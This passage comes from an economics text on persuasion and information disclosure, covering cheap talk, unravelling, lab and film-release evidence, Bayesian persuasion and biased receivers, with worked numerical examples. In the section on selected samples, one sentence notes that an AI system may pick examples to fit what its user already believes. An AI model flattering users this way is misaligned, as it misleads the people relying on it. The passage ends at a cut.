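A receiver who lets the sender have x + b loses b². Subtracting this from the receiver's loss under cheap talk leaves 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3, which is positive whenever N is 2 or more. So whenever cheap talk conveys any information in this model, the receiver would do better to obey the sender. The proportional gap is largest when the bias is small. At b = 0.01, the sophisticated receiver loses 0.0033 and the obedient one loses 0.0001. Ottaviani shows that the ranking also holds when the sender's information is imperfect.

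A large enough bias reverses it. On the scale from 0 to 1, the naive receiver loses b² in every state up to 1 − b and less above that, which comes to

(1 − b) · b² + b³/3 = b² − 2b³/3

A receiver who ignores the sender and acts at 0.5 loses 1/12. A naive receiver loses more than that once b exceeds roughly 0.33, and would then do better with no adviser. When b is between 0.25 and 0.33, a sophisticated receiver can learn nothing from the sender, but a naive receiver still loses less by believing every message than by acting alone.

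Economists usually approach this comparison by asking whether a manager should seek advice from a biased expert or hand over the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that handing it over is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. If that uncertainty covered a scale ten times as long, for instance, the critical bias would be 3.3 instead of 0.33. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the manager worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly argues that delegating particular types of problem to a moderately misaligned AI system can be rational if the system is sufficiently better informed.

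A manager who knows the bias can improve on full delegation by forbidding any action above 1 − b. The loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087 for b = 0.1, and it doesn't exceed 1/12 for any bias up to one half. A naive receiver can't do this, because choosing the limit requires knowing the expert's bias.

The case for delegation also weakens if the manager is unsure about the expert's bias. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, find that asking for advice can then be better. Ottaviani works out an example in which the expert is equally likely to want b too much or b too little. If b is 0.1, a sophisticated receiver who hears 0.5 knows that the truth is 0.4 or 0.6, with even odds, and so acts at 0.5. Over most of the scale, this receiver rightly takes the message at face value. Near the ends, the receiver never acts below b or above 1 − b, and the result is as good as delegation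 with the best possible limits.

None of this is a reason for an individual to become trusting. The benefit of a wholly naive audience depends on the sender knowing that no one will correct the message. Once the sender reports x + b on that basis, any single receiver gains by subtracting b, and a sender who expects this will inflate more. A client who merely resolves to believe the adviser can still make that correction, whereas a manager who delegates the decision cannot.

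### Educating part of the audience

If an effort to protect naive receivers teaches only some of them about the sender's incentives, those who remain naive face a sender who exaggerates more.

With b = 0.1 and a scale with no top, 100 naive receivers lose 0.01 each, or 1.00 in total. Educating 50 of them eliminates their losses, a gain of 0.50, but raises the loss of each of the other 50 from 0.01 to 0.04, an increase of 1.50 for that group. The total loss therefore doubles to 2.00.

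On this scale, the harm comes entirely from the extra inflation, because sophisticated receivers still learn x exactly. On a scale with a top, the sender also reveals fewer states exactly, a further harm that Ottaviani and Squintani stress. The damage to those who remain naive carries over to such a scale in the worked case, though Ottaviani had earlier conjectured that it might not. The average loss rises from 0.009 when everyone is naive to 0.033 when a quarter are, and falls only to 0.031 when that last quarter is educated.

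People may also choose to educate themselves. Suppose that seeing through the sender takes effort worth 0.04, again with no top to the scale. If everyone is naive, nobody makes the effort, because a naive receiver loses only 0.01. Ottaviani points out another equilibrium, in which half the audience makes the effort. The naive half then lose 0.04 each and the others put in effort worth 0.04 each, so everyone is worse off than if all had stayed naive. This second equilibrium is unstable, because if a few more people become sophisticated, the sender exaggerates more and the rest have more reason to follow.

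This counts against education in practice only if the sender notices that the naive share has changed. If the share falls from a half to a quarter while the sender still believes it is a half, the message stays at x + 0.2. The newly educated, provided they know what the sender believes, each reduce their loss by 0.04 without making anyone else worse off.

The objection to education also depends on naive receivers being the main restraint on the sender. If a sender facing one receiver of unknown type also bears a penalty for lying of k · (m − x)², from law or conscience, the same derivative as before gives an inflation of b/(α + k) instead of b/α. With k = 1, a fall in α from 1 to 0.5 raises the inflation only from 0.05 to 0.067. Those who stay naive still lose more, 0.0044 instead of 0.0025, but the average loss drops from 0.0025 to 0.0022. In general, further education lowers the average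 loss once k is larger than α. The objection is therefore much weaker where false statements carry real penalties.

Research on consumer contracts has found the same side effect through other mechanisms. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) describes a policy that makes some consumers sophisticated. Those who remain naive respond less to being exploited, so the firm exploits them more. The paper contrasts this with Kosfeld and Schüwer (2017), in which education cuts the firm's revenue from hidden charges and the firm raises its prices to other consumers. It also finds that a good policy can reduce the number of sophisticated consumers, because people have less need to be on guard when firms exploit them less. A regulator who judged such a policy by the number of sophisticated consumers would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

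### Reducing the bias

Lowering b has no such side effect. Suppose the naive share α is 0.5 and the bias b is 0.1, on a scale with no top. Halving the naive share raises each remaining naive receiver's loss from 0.04 to 0.16 and the average loss across all receivers from 0.02 to 0.04. Halving the bias instead cuts each naive receiver's loss to 0.01 and the average to 0.005. Sophisticated receivers lose nothing in either case. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would gain from the smaller bias because the block of states at the top would shrink from 0.24 to 0.12. They need to know that the bias has fallen, or they will subtract too much.

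The bias often comes from a third party. In Ottaviani's model of financial advice, a fund company pays the adviser a commission on what the client invests, and the adviser also cares about the client. The bias, b, is the commission rate divided by the weight the adviser puts on the client's welfare. If all clients are sophisticated, the commission makes the advice vaguer without raising the average investment, so the fund company gains nothing by paying it. If some clients are naive, the average investment rises by b, and when the scale has no upper limit, this holds however few of them there are.

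The same reasoning applies to a bank that employs both analysts and investment bankers. Kartik and colleagues argue that if some clients are naive, the bank may not separate the two groups unless it is forced to, because it profits from deceiving those clients. A compulsory barrier between research and banking would protect naive clients without harming sophisticated ones, who can decode the reports either way.

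US regulators imposed such a barrier after the dot-com boom, in a settlement with twelve investment banks that included a ban on free communication between the two departments. In December 2025 the SEC consented to end these restrictions, subject to court approval. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks had argued that the restrictions were no longer necessary. Cook, who runs FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*, arguing that the rules for share research have changed since the settlement. If the newer rules keep analysts' bias as low as the barrier did, the model provides no grounds for objecting. It would not justify relaxing the rules merely because fewer investors are naive than in 2000, since the remaining naive investors would then have more to lose.

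### Paying for credulity

In Zhou's model, an advertiser pays to make some consumers naive. Sophisticated consumers who can see how much the advertiser has done may gain, because they can then work back to x. Suppose that b = 0.1 and the advertiser makes 60 per cent of the audience naive, on a scale with no top. The sophisticated 40 per cent lose nothing, while the rest overshoot by 0.17 and lose 0.028 each. Zhou's conclusion that deceptive power can benefit receivers therefore holds for the sophisticated consumers. On a scale with a top, Zhou constructs an equilibrium in which the advertiser pays to make consumers naive only when x is below some threshold. Above it, the advertiser makes nobody naive, and consumers learn only that x lies in some interval.

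When spending is hidden, no equilibrium reveals x exactly, because the advertiser would then secretly create no naive consumers. If the scale has a top and the bias is small, Crawford–Sobel-type equilibria still exist, in which there are no naive consumers and the advertiser reveals only the interval containing x. No one is deceived, but sophisticated consumers know less than they would if they could observe the advertiser's spending. Zhou finds much the same when the advertiser has to invest before learning x, as a firm does when it trains its sales staff.

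These results assume that the advertiser has an ideal level of sales, x + b, and dislikes exceeding it. A shop that earns the same margin on every extra unit has no such ideal, so it would have no reason to stop secretly creating naive consumers as long as the extra sales covered the cost. Sophisticated consumers could then not rely on the presence of naive ones to limit the shop's claims.

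## Silence, omission and vagueness

Many senders cannot safely lie, but they can stay silent or make true, vague statements. A jeweller who guarantees a diamond's weight has to take the diamond back if the stated weight is wrong, and truth-in-advertising laws put other sellers in a similar position. In the standard model of this verifiable disclosure, the sender wants the receiver's estimate of x, here the quality of a product, to be as high as possible, instead of having an ideal action x + b. The receiver wants the estimate to be accurate.

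A sophisticated receiver learns x exactly, although the two sides' interests are further apart than in the worked cheap-talk example. If some receivers are naive, the worst sellers stay silent, and even sophisticated receivers learn less.

### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples and know the seller has counted the apples inside. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have mentioned them and charged more.

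The reasoning takes several steps when there are more grades of quality. Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and proving it costs nothing.

1. If every seller were silent, buyers would estimate quality at the average, 3. Sellers of grades 4 and 5 would do better by disclosing.
2. Silence would then come only from grades 1, 2 and 3, so buyers would lower their estimate to 2. Grade 3 would now gain by disclosing.
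3. With only grades 1 and 2 silent, the estimate would fall to 1.5, and grade 2 would disclose.
4. Only grade 1 would be left. Buyers would take silence to mean 1, and a grade 1 seller would do equally well by speaking or keeping quiet.

Economists call this unravelling. Nobody has to live through the steps, since in equilibrium both sides have already thought them through.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result by comparing averages. A seller can always prove the exact quality, so no seller accepts a buyer's estimate that is too low. Buyers who understand how sellers behave are right on average. If no estimate is too low and the average is correct, none can be too high, so every buyer knows the true quality. A buyer committed to ignoring the seller would produce a different equilibrium, similar to babbling in cheap talk. Milgrom rules it out because a buyer who is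 shown proof of quality has no reason to ignore it.

The argument works even for a monopolist whose customers will never return. Grossman uses it to argue that where disclosure and checking cost nothing and buyers are rational, a law against lying is enough, and the law need not require sellers to disclose particular facts.

### How naive receivers stop it

Milgrom's proof needs buyers who are right on average, and naive buyers are not. Let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let a share α of receivers read silence as no news at all, so that they keep the estimate they started with, 1/2. Suppose the sender stays silent when x is below some threshold t. Sophisticated receivers know t and estimate t/2. The average estimate after silence is

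(1 − α) · t/2 + α · 1/2

A sender who discloses gets the estimate x. At the threshold the sender must be indifferent, so

t = (1 − α) · t/2 + α/2, and therefore **t = α/(1 + α)**.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) gives the result in this form and traces it to Eyster and Rabin's work on cursed equilibrium. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3. The average quality of sellers who stay silent is then 1/6, which sophisticated receivers estimate correctly, but naive receivers still assume 1/2. A seller with a worthless product therefore gets an average estimate of 1/3 by staying silent.

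The table gives the threshold and each group's expected squared error for other values of α.

| Naive share α | Silent below | True average behind silence | Naive receiver's loss | Sophisticated receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.042 | – |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
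| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Having fewer naive receivers makes the remaining ones better off when senders withhold information, but worse off when senders exaggerate. A silent seller gains only from people who fail to infer bad news from the silence. As their number falls, sellers gain less from silence, more of them disclose, and the remaining naive receivers see more of the truth. The effect is small at first and grows as naive receivers become rare. The objection that educating some people harms the rest therefore does not apply to sellers who can hide facts but cannot misstate them.

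A naive share of the audience lets sophisticated receivers infer an exaggerating sender's quality exactly, but it makes a silent sender's quality harder to infer, because a sender of any quality between 0 and t could be silent.

### Testing the inference in a laboratory

Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in practice, but this can happen for reasons unrelated to naivety. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, removed those reasons in a laboratory game. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender could report the number or skip, at no cost, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Everybody knew these rules, including that a blank screen meant the sender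 had chosen to skip.

The 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played in three groups. Two groups learned nothing about the outcome of each round. In one of these, people kept the same role throughout, and in the other they switched at random. The third group also switched roles but saw the secret number, the guess and their own payoff after every round. Jin and colleagues report these averages over all 45 rounds:

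| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

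Unravelling went most of the way but stopped at 2. Receivers without feedback guessed about 2.25 after silence, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by staying silent, and more than half did so. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3. The average guess without feedback was about 40 per cent of the way from the truth to 3, roughly what one would see if two in five receivers were fully naive. Some of the gap may be due to confusion, because a few subjects misread the number even when the sender had reported it. Jin and colleagues used those mistakes to estimate both confusion and any wish to be generous to the sender, and found that the two together could not explain the guesses after silence. They estimated that most individuals were close to either fully naive or not naive at all.

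After the last round, the experimenters asked people what they thought the other side had been doing. Senders were nearly right. Those with fixed roles estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after silence, and the true average was 2.24. Receivers thought that senders had reported a 2 only about 27 per cent of the time, when the true rate was above 40 per cent, and they also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. A receiver who believes that many 2s and 3s go unreported will guess too high after silence. In the groups with changing roles, people who had withheld low numbers themselves were still not suspicious enough of others who did so.

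Higher stakes did not help receivers. When the fixed-role group made one more decision for ten times the money, receivers lost about the same fraction of what they could have earned, while senders came closer to their best choice. Seeing how often senders had reported and withheld each number did not help the other two groups either. Over the next five rounds, their guesses after silence were, if anything, slightly higher.

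Repeated feedback did help. In the last 15 rounds, the receivers who saw each result guessed 1.50 on average after silence, close to the true average of 1.46. But when asked afterwards, they underestimated by 18 percentage points how often senders had reported a 2. They seem to have learned to guess low without learning why, and that habit may not transfer to other settings. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which subjects had trouble applying what they had learned when the number of possible states changed. A shopper who has learned to distrust an unlabelled cereal may have to learn again with salad dressing, whose fat content is much harder to notice afterwards.

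### Films without reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release. When they don't, the trade calls the release a cold opening. A studio knows how good its film is, so by the unravelling argument audiences should assume the worst of a film that critics have not seen, and only the worst films should open cold.

*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 films that went on wide release in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Allowing for quality, budget, advertising and other differences, cold-opened films earned 10 to 30 per cent more at the domestic box office than the others. The cold-opened films were mostly bad, averaging 30 out of 100 on Metacritic, a website that combines critics' ratings, and none scored above 67, according to the companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking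 in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013).

Two findings suggest that audiences overestimated these films, which higher revenue alone would not show. On IMDb, viewers rated cold-opened films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, as disappointed viewers would. The extra revenue was also smaller in foreign markets, especially Mexico, where films typically arrived after the American reviews had come out.

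The studios chose which films to withhold, so the comparison cannot establish cause. They might have withheld bad films that happened to have a good trailer. Brown and colleagues reply that studios should then have gained by advertising such films heavily, but that heavy advertising went with lower revenue for cold openings. A more serious problem is that the effect is clear only from 2006 onwards. In the earlier years it was small and statistically insignificant, and when Brown and colleagues matched cold-opened films to similar ones, it turned slightly negative. Only 43 of the 778 films from those years opened cold, so the estimate is imprecise, but naive audiences should have made cold openings just as profitable then. The studios seem to have noticed the opportunity later, since the share of films opening cold rose from 6 per cent to 18 per cent.

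Subjects in the experiment could not overlook the blank screen, but many people who buy a cinema ticket probably do not know whether critics have seen the film, so they never ask why the studio kept quiet. The studio profits equally from filmgoers who do not notice its silence and those who notice but think nothing of it, but the difference matters for the remedy. A notice that no critic had seen the film would help the first group, but not necessarily the second.

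### True but vague

Most sellers with something to hide say something vague instead of staying silent. A university that ranks tenth calls itself a top-ten university, and a wine labelled only "France" probably isn't from Bordeaux. Grossman's buyers treat such statements as they treat silence, and assume the worst that the statement allows. If the seller says there are at least six apples in the box, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

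Deversi and colleagues compare two rules for the sender. Under precise language, the sender must either state x exactly or stay silent, which gives the threshold α/(1 + α). Under flexible language, the sender may name any range that contains x. If some receivers are naive, the best message is "between x and 1". The lower end separates the sender from senders with a lower x, and sophisticated receivers take x to be exactly that lower end. The upper end raises the estimate of naive receivers, who take the middle of the range, (x + 1)/2.

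When half the audience is naive and x is 0.4, a sender under the precise rule reports 0.4 and everyone believes it. Under the flexible rule, the sender says "at least 0.4", and naive receivers estimate 0.7. When x is 0.2, the sender stays silent under the precise rule, and naive receivers estimate 0.5. Under the flexible rule, the sender says "at least 0.2", and they estimate 0.6, which is further from the truth even though the statement contains more information than silence.

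Averaged over all values of x, a naive receiver's squared error under the flexible rule is 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the naive share. This is the same error as hearing nothing and always guessing 1/2. Under the precise rule, the naive receiver's average error is at most 0.042. Sophisticated receivers prefer the flexible rule because they then always learn x, but they gain little from it. With α = 0.5, the average loss across the audience is 0.042 under the flexible rule and 0.022 under the precise one. Deversi and colleagues prove that the precise rule gives the lower average loss for any naive share. This holds even when nearly everyone is sophisticated, because silence then almost disappears and sophisticated receivers lose very little under the precise rule.

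The experimenters tested the two rules on 158 people in Munich. Quality ran from 0 to 5, and participants played 15 rounds, changing partners and getting feedback after each. Under the flexible rule, the most common message for every quality except 1 was the one the model predicts. Senders with a 1 more often said nothing. When receivers heard a vague message or silence, their guesses clustered at the bottom and the exact middle of the range. The guesses averaged a quarter of the way up the range, while the true quality averaged about an eighth. The experimenters classified 57 per cent of receivers as sophisticated.

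Naive receivers' mistakes were smaller under the precise rule, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but the improvement across all receivers was small and statistically insignificant. Deversi and colleagues attribute this to a few senders who had the highest quality and inexplicably did not disclose it. This happened 12 times in 1,185 observations, 11 of them under the precise rule, and without those cases the overall improvement is significant at the 10 per cent level. Dropping them is questionable, because if good sellers who are not allowed to be vague sometimes say nothing instead, their silence is a drawback of the rule. This drawback may be temporary, since the share of top-quality senders who disclosed under the precise rule rose from 71 per cent in the first five rounds to 93 per cent afterwards.

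Real sellers already work under such rules. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest gives both a numerical mark and a verbal grade such as "very good", and a manufacturer that advertises the result must include the numerical mark.

A sender can also mislead by choosing which true, precise facts to report. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. Suppose a product's quality is the average of ten test scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer has time for three. The best three will typically be about 91, 82 and 73. A buyer who treats them as a fair sample estimates the quality at 82. A sophisticated buyer reasons that the other seven scores must be below 73, so they average about 36, and estimates the quality at 50. To make this correction, the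 buyer must know that there were ten scores.

People who could draw the sceptical conclusion sometimes prefer not to. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) had subjects play 2,000 disclosure games without feedback. For some receivers the hidden fact was a meaningless number, and for others it reflected how well they had done in an IQ test. When the sender gained from making receivers think they had done well, the sceptical reading of a vague message was that they had done badly, and receivers were less sceptical than those judging a meaningless number in the equivalent game. When the sceptical reading was flattering, they were no more sceptical than usual. Receivers who had scored higher on the test drew sceptical inferences more often.

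### Silence with an innocent cause

Unravelling assumes that the sender has the evidence, that disclosing it is free and that the receiver knows both. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but often nobody can verify that. Merrill Lynch's analysts did not cover any company they would have rated below a 3, but they presumably left out some other companies for lack of time. A receiver who is only mildly suspicious of silence may therefore be right.

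*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two main innocent explanations for silence in one theory. In the first, which goes back to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), the sender may have no evidence and be unable to prove that. Suppose everyone is sophisticated, quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, and the sender has no evidence one time in four. Senders with evidence then stay silent when quality is below 1/3. Half of all silences come from senders with no evidence, where quality averages 1/2, and half come from senders hiding evidence, where it averages 1/6, so the correct estimate after silence is 1/3.

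The threshold and the average estimate after silence were also 1/3 when half the audience was naive and every sender had evidence. An observer who saw only which sellers kept quiet and what buyers were willing to pay could not tell the two situations apart. They differ in the true average quality of the silent sellers, which is 1/6 when half the audience is naive and 1/3 in the other case. Incomplete disclosure in a market is therefore not enough to show that buyers are naive, which requires comparing their beliefs with the true quality.

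Jin and colleagues could make that comparison directly, and their subjects knew that every sender had seen the number and could report it for free. The film studies approximate the comparison using the ratings of disappointed viewers. Like the senders in the experiment, a studio can hardly claim that it has nothing to show.

When many senders are silent because they have no evidence, assuming the worst is also a mistake, and it can be a larger one than ignoring the silence. In the example with no naive receivers, a receiver who reads silence as 0 is off by 1/3 on average, while one who ignores it and stays at 1/2 is off by only 1/6. But senders without evidence also make it easier for others to hide bad evidence. If a quarter of senders have no evidence and half the audience is naive, the threshold below which informed senders stay silent rises from 1/3 to 0.42, although the naive estimate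 of 1/2 is now closer to the true average behind silence, which is 0.34. The direction of this effect matches two experiments that Hagenbach and Saucet cite, one by King and Wallin and one by Dickhaut and colleagues, in which unravelling failed more often when the sender was less likely to be informed.

The second innocent explanation is that disclosure can be costly, because it may require an audit or give competitors useful information. If disclosing costs the sender 0.1 on the same scale, senders with quality below 0.2 stay silent even when receivers are sophisticated, and those receivers should estimate a silent sender's quality at 0.1. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer implies the lowest possible quality. Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost vary between senders, with each sender knowing only their own, and treat a lack of evidence as an infinite cost. They find support for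 this model in managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. Many of these forecasts contain bad news, which simpler theories with the same cost for every sender cannot explain.

How suspicious a receiver should be thus depends on whether the seller would have run the test and what it would have cost to publish the result. Senders can influence these facts. Jin and colleagues mention a theory by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) in which a seller chooses not to test a product because buyers who know that a result exists will demand to see it. The seller can then truthfully say that there is nothing to disclose.

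## Designed evidence and supplied interpretations

A sender who decides whether to test a product can usually also decide how to test it. Choosing the test design gives the sender influence even over a receiver who reads every result correctly and knows why the sender picked that test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants every verdict to be right.

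### The prosecutor and the judge

In the example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor and the judge both know this. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Before learning anything about the defendant, the prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, what to ask the experts and which forensic tests to order. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

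The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and would convict only the guilty 30 per cent after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. A judge who sees an incriminating result puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50 per cent and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

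Seventy of the 100 verdicts are correct, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everybody. But the judge now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

Now suppose the judge believes the word "guilty" in any report. The prosecutor can commission an investigation that returns "guilty" for every defendant and report the result honestly. Convictions rise to 100 per cent and correct verdicts fall to 30 per cent.

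The sophisticated judge avoids this by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The rule takes account of how often an innocent person would have produced the same result, so a result that turns up for everybody does not change the judge's belief. Over many cases, the revised beliefs average out to the starting belief, here 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.3. Since each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, the judge cannot convict more than 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule puts no other limit on the beliefs a sender can bring about, but this one ensures that the judge never does worse on average than by ignoring the investigation.

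Economists call the duty to report "commitment", and the prosecutor needs it to persuade a sophisticated judge. A prosecutor who saw the result in private and could report anything would always report guilt, so the judge would ignore the report and acquit everyone. A naive judge would convict everyone with or without the duty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that the outcome stays the same under a weaker commitment, where the prosecutor may withhold results but not falsify them, provided the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose. Medical journals enforce a similar condition when they refuse to consider a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. With a rational receiver, no form of communication can give the sender a larger gain than full commitment does. In the example, a conviction rate above 60 per cent would therefore mean that the judge was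 making a mistake.

### A judge who updates too little

Not every mistake by the receiver helps the sender. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the analysis to receivers who make mistakes when updating their beliefs. A sender does best with a receiver who adopts any belief the sender suggests, and worst with one who never changes their mind. Many people fall between the two and move in the right direction but not far enough. Like a cursed player, they give weight χ to their starting belief and the remaining weight to the correct updated belief.

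With χ = ½, the judge's belief reaches 50 per cent only when the correct belief is 70 per cent. The prosecutor therefore has to design a stricter investigation, which still incriminates all 30 guilty defendants but only about 13 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge now convicts 43 people and gets 87 verdicts right, compared with 70 for a judge who updates beliefs correctly. Underreaction works here like a higher standard of proof, and de Clippel and Zhang find a similar effect for a customer biased against a product, who may do better on average than an unbiased one. But once χ exceeds about 0.71, no evidence is strong enough to make the judge convict anyone, and the number of correct verdicts falls back to 70.

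Their general results apply to any receiver whose belief depends only on what the correct belief would be, not on how the evidence arrived. They prove that for these receivers, no two ways of updating can be ranked from the sender's point of view across all decisions, as long as different correct beliefs always lead to different mistaken ones. So a sender may prefer a rational receiver for one decision and a biased receiver for another.

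The slow judge loses some of this protection if the prosecutor can present more evidence. After the first investigation clears a defendant, the prosecutor knows that the defendant is innocent, but the judge's belief in guilt has fallen only to 15 per cent. A positive result on a second test that incriminates every guilty person and 3 per cent of innocent ones is then enough to convict. The second test raises convictions from about 43 to nearly 45 in 100, and all the additional people convicted are innocent. Azrieli and Das (2025) prove in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who wants one of two actions gains from further signals under quite general conditions. Their result assumes that the judge treats 15 per cent as a new starting belief. If the judge first combined all the evidence correctly and only then underreacted, the prosecutor would gain nothing from a second test.

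### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the prosecutor calls three experts who all rely on a single laboratory test. A judge who treats their opinions as independent counts the test three times. Economists call this correlation neglect, and it removes the limit on how often the prosecutor can win a conviction.

Let the test incriminate every guilty defendant and a fraction f of innocent ones. One incriminating result multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/f. The starting odds are 3 to 7, so a judge who counts the result K times arrives at odds of

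(3/7) · (1/f)^K

The judge convicts when the odds of guilt reach 1, so the prosecutor can use a test with f = (3/7)^(1/K). As K grows, the prosecutor can still win a conviction with a worse and worse test.

| Times the judge counts the test | Innocent people it incriminates | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 75% | 83% | 47% |
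| 10 | 92% | 94% | 36% |

A sophisticated judge who heard two experts cite the second test would put the probability of guilt at only 40 per cent and acquit. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) studied this error in general. As Azrieli and Das describe the 2022 result, a sender who can send enough signals can give a receiver who makes this error any beliefs in each state.

One crude defence is to form a separate belief from each expert's opinion and then average these beliefs. de Clippel and Zhang note that copies do not mislead a receiver who does this. But the receiver would also give three experts who ran separate tests and found the same thing no more weight than one.

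### A sample picked for its results

A receiver can also go wrong by treating a selected sample as a random one. For his management book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had performed exceptionally well for 15 years, looked for what they had in common, and proposed that other firms could become great by doing the same. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) followed the 11 companies for nearly 20 more years and found that their shares did slightly worse than the market.

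Luck alone can produce a group like this. If 1,000 firms each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, on average about 18 of them will beat it in at least 12 years out of 15. Someone who picked 11 firms at random and found that they all had such a record would be right to conclude that they were special. But searching all 1,000 for good records would reveal nothing about management, and the searcher should expect the chosen firms to beat the market half the time from then on. As with the best three test scores out of ten, a reader has to know the size of the pool and how the author picked from it. The same applies when an AI system selects examples to fit what its user already believes.

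The later record does not prove that the 11 firms were merely lucky. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so even a very well-run company may later earn only average returns. Collins replied to critics that the reasons for a winning streak remain worth studying after it ends, just as exercise remains healthy for people who have given it up. His point is fair, but it assumes that the habits caused the streak, which we cannot infer from a sample of firms chosen for their success.

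### Missing the link between two facts

Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, consider a receiver who reads the evidence correctly but has a wrong picture of the world. In their example, a company that cares only about profit is deciding whether to build a factory. It asks a consultant, who cares only about sustainability, to investigate and recommend whether to go ahead. The company knows that 35 per cent of such projects are sustainable and 30 per cent are profitable, but it wrongly assumes that sustainability and profitability are unrelated.

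The first row of the table is Senkov and Kerman's own example, in which sustainable projects are more likely than others to be profitable. In the last row, they are less likely to be.

| | Sustainable, profitable | Sustainable, loss-making | Unsustainable, profitable | Unsustainable, loss-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive link | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| What the naive company believes | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.455 |
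| Negative link | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

When the link is positive, the consultant would like to recommend every sustainable project and no others. But a sophisticated company would then see that most recommended projects lose money, and would stop them all. To keep the recommendation convincing, the consultant also recommends a third of the projects that are profitable but unsustainable. Half of the recommended projects then make money, which is just enough for the company not to stop them. The consultant gets the preferred decision 95 per cent of the time, and the company makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time, the same as if it stopped every project.

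A naive company underestimates how many sustainable projects are profitable, so it is harder to convince. The consultant has to recommend 72 per cent of the profitable but unsustainable projects, rather than one third. The company makes the right decision 76 per cent of the time, and the consultant's success rate falls to 89 per cent.

With a negative link, the same assumption makes the company too easy to convince. The consultant can recommend all the sustainable projects that are profitable, three in seven of the sustainable projects that lose money, and no unsustainable ones. The company believes that half of the recommended projects are profitable, but only 28 per cent are. It makes the right decision only 62 per cent of the time, less often than if it had never hired the consultant. The consultant's success rate rises from 75 to 83 per cent.

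Senkov and Kerman prove that the receiver gains from this kind of naivety exactly when it leads them to underestimate how often the two sides want the same decision. In this example, the two sides agree when a project is both sustainable and profitable, or neither. The company puts the probability of agreement at 56 per cent, but the true figure is 65 per cent with the positive link and 45 per cent with the negative one.

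### Stories fitted to known facts

A sender who has no control over the evidence, because everybody has already seen it, may still be able to persuade by explaining what it means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. Before seeing the record, the investor considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely.

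Two stories explain the record:

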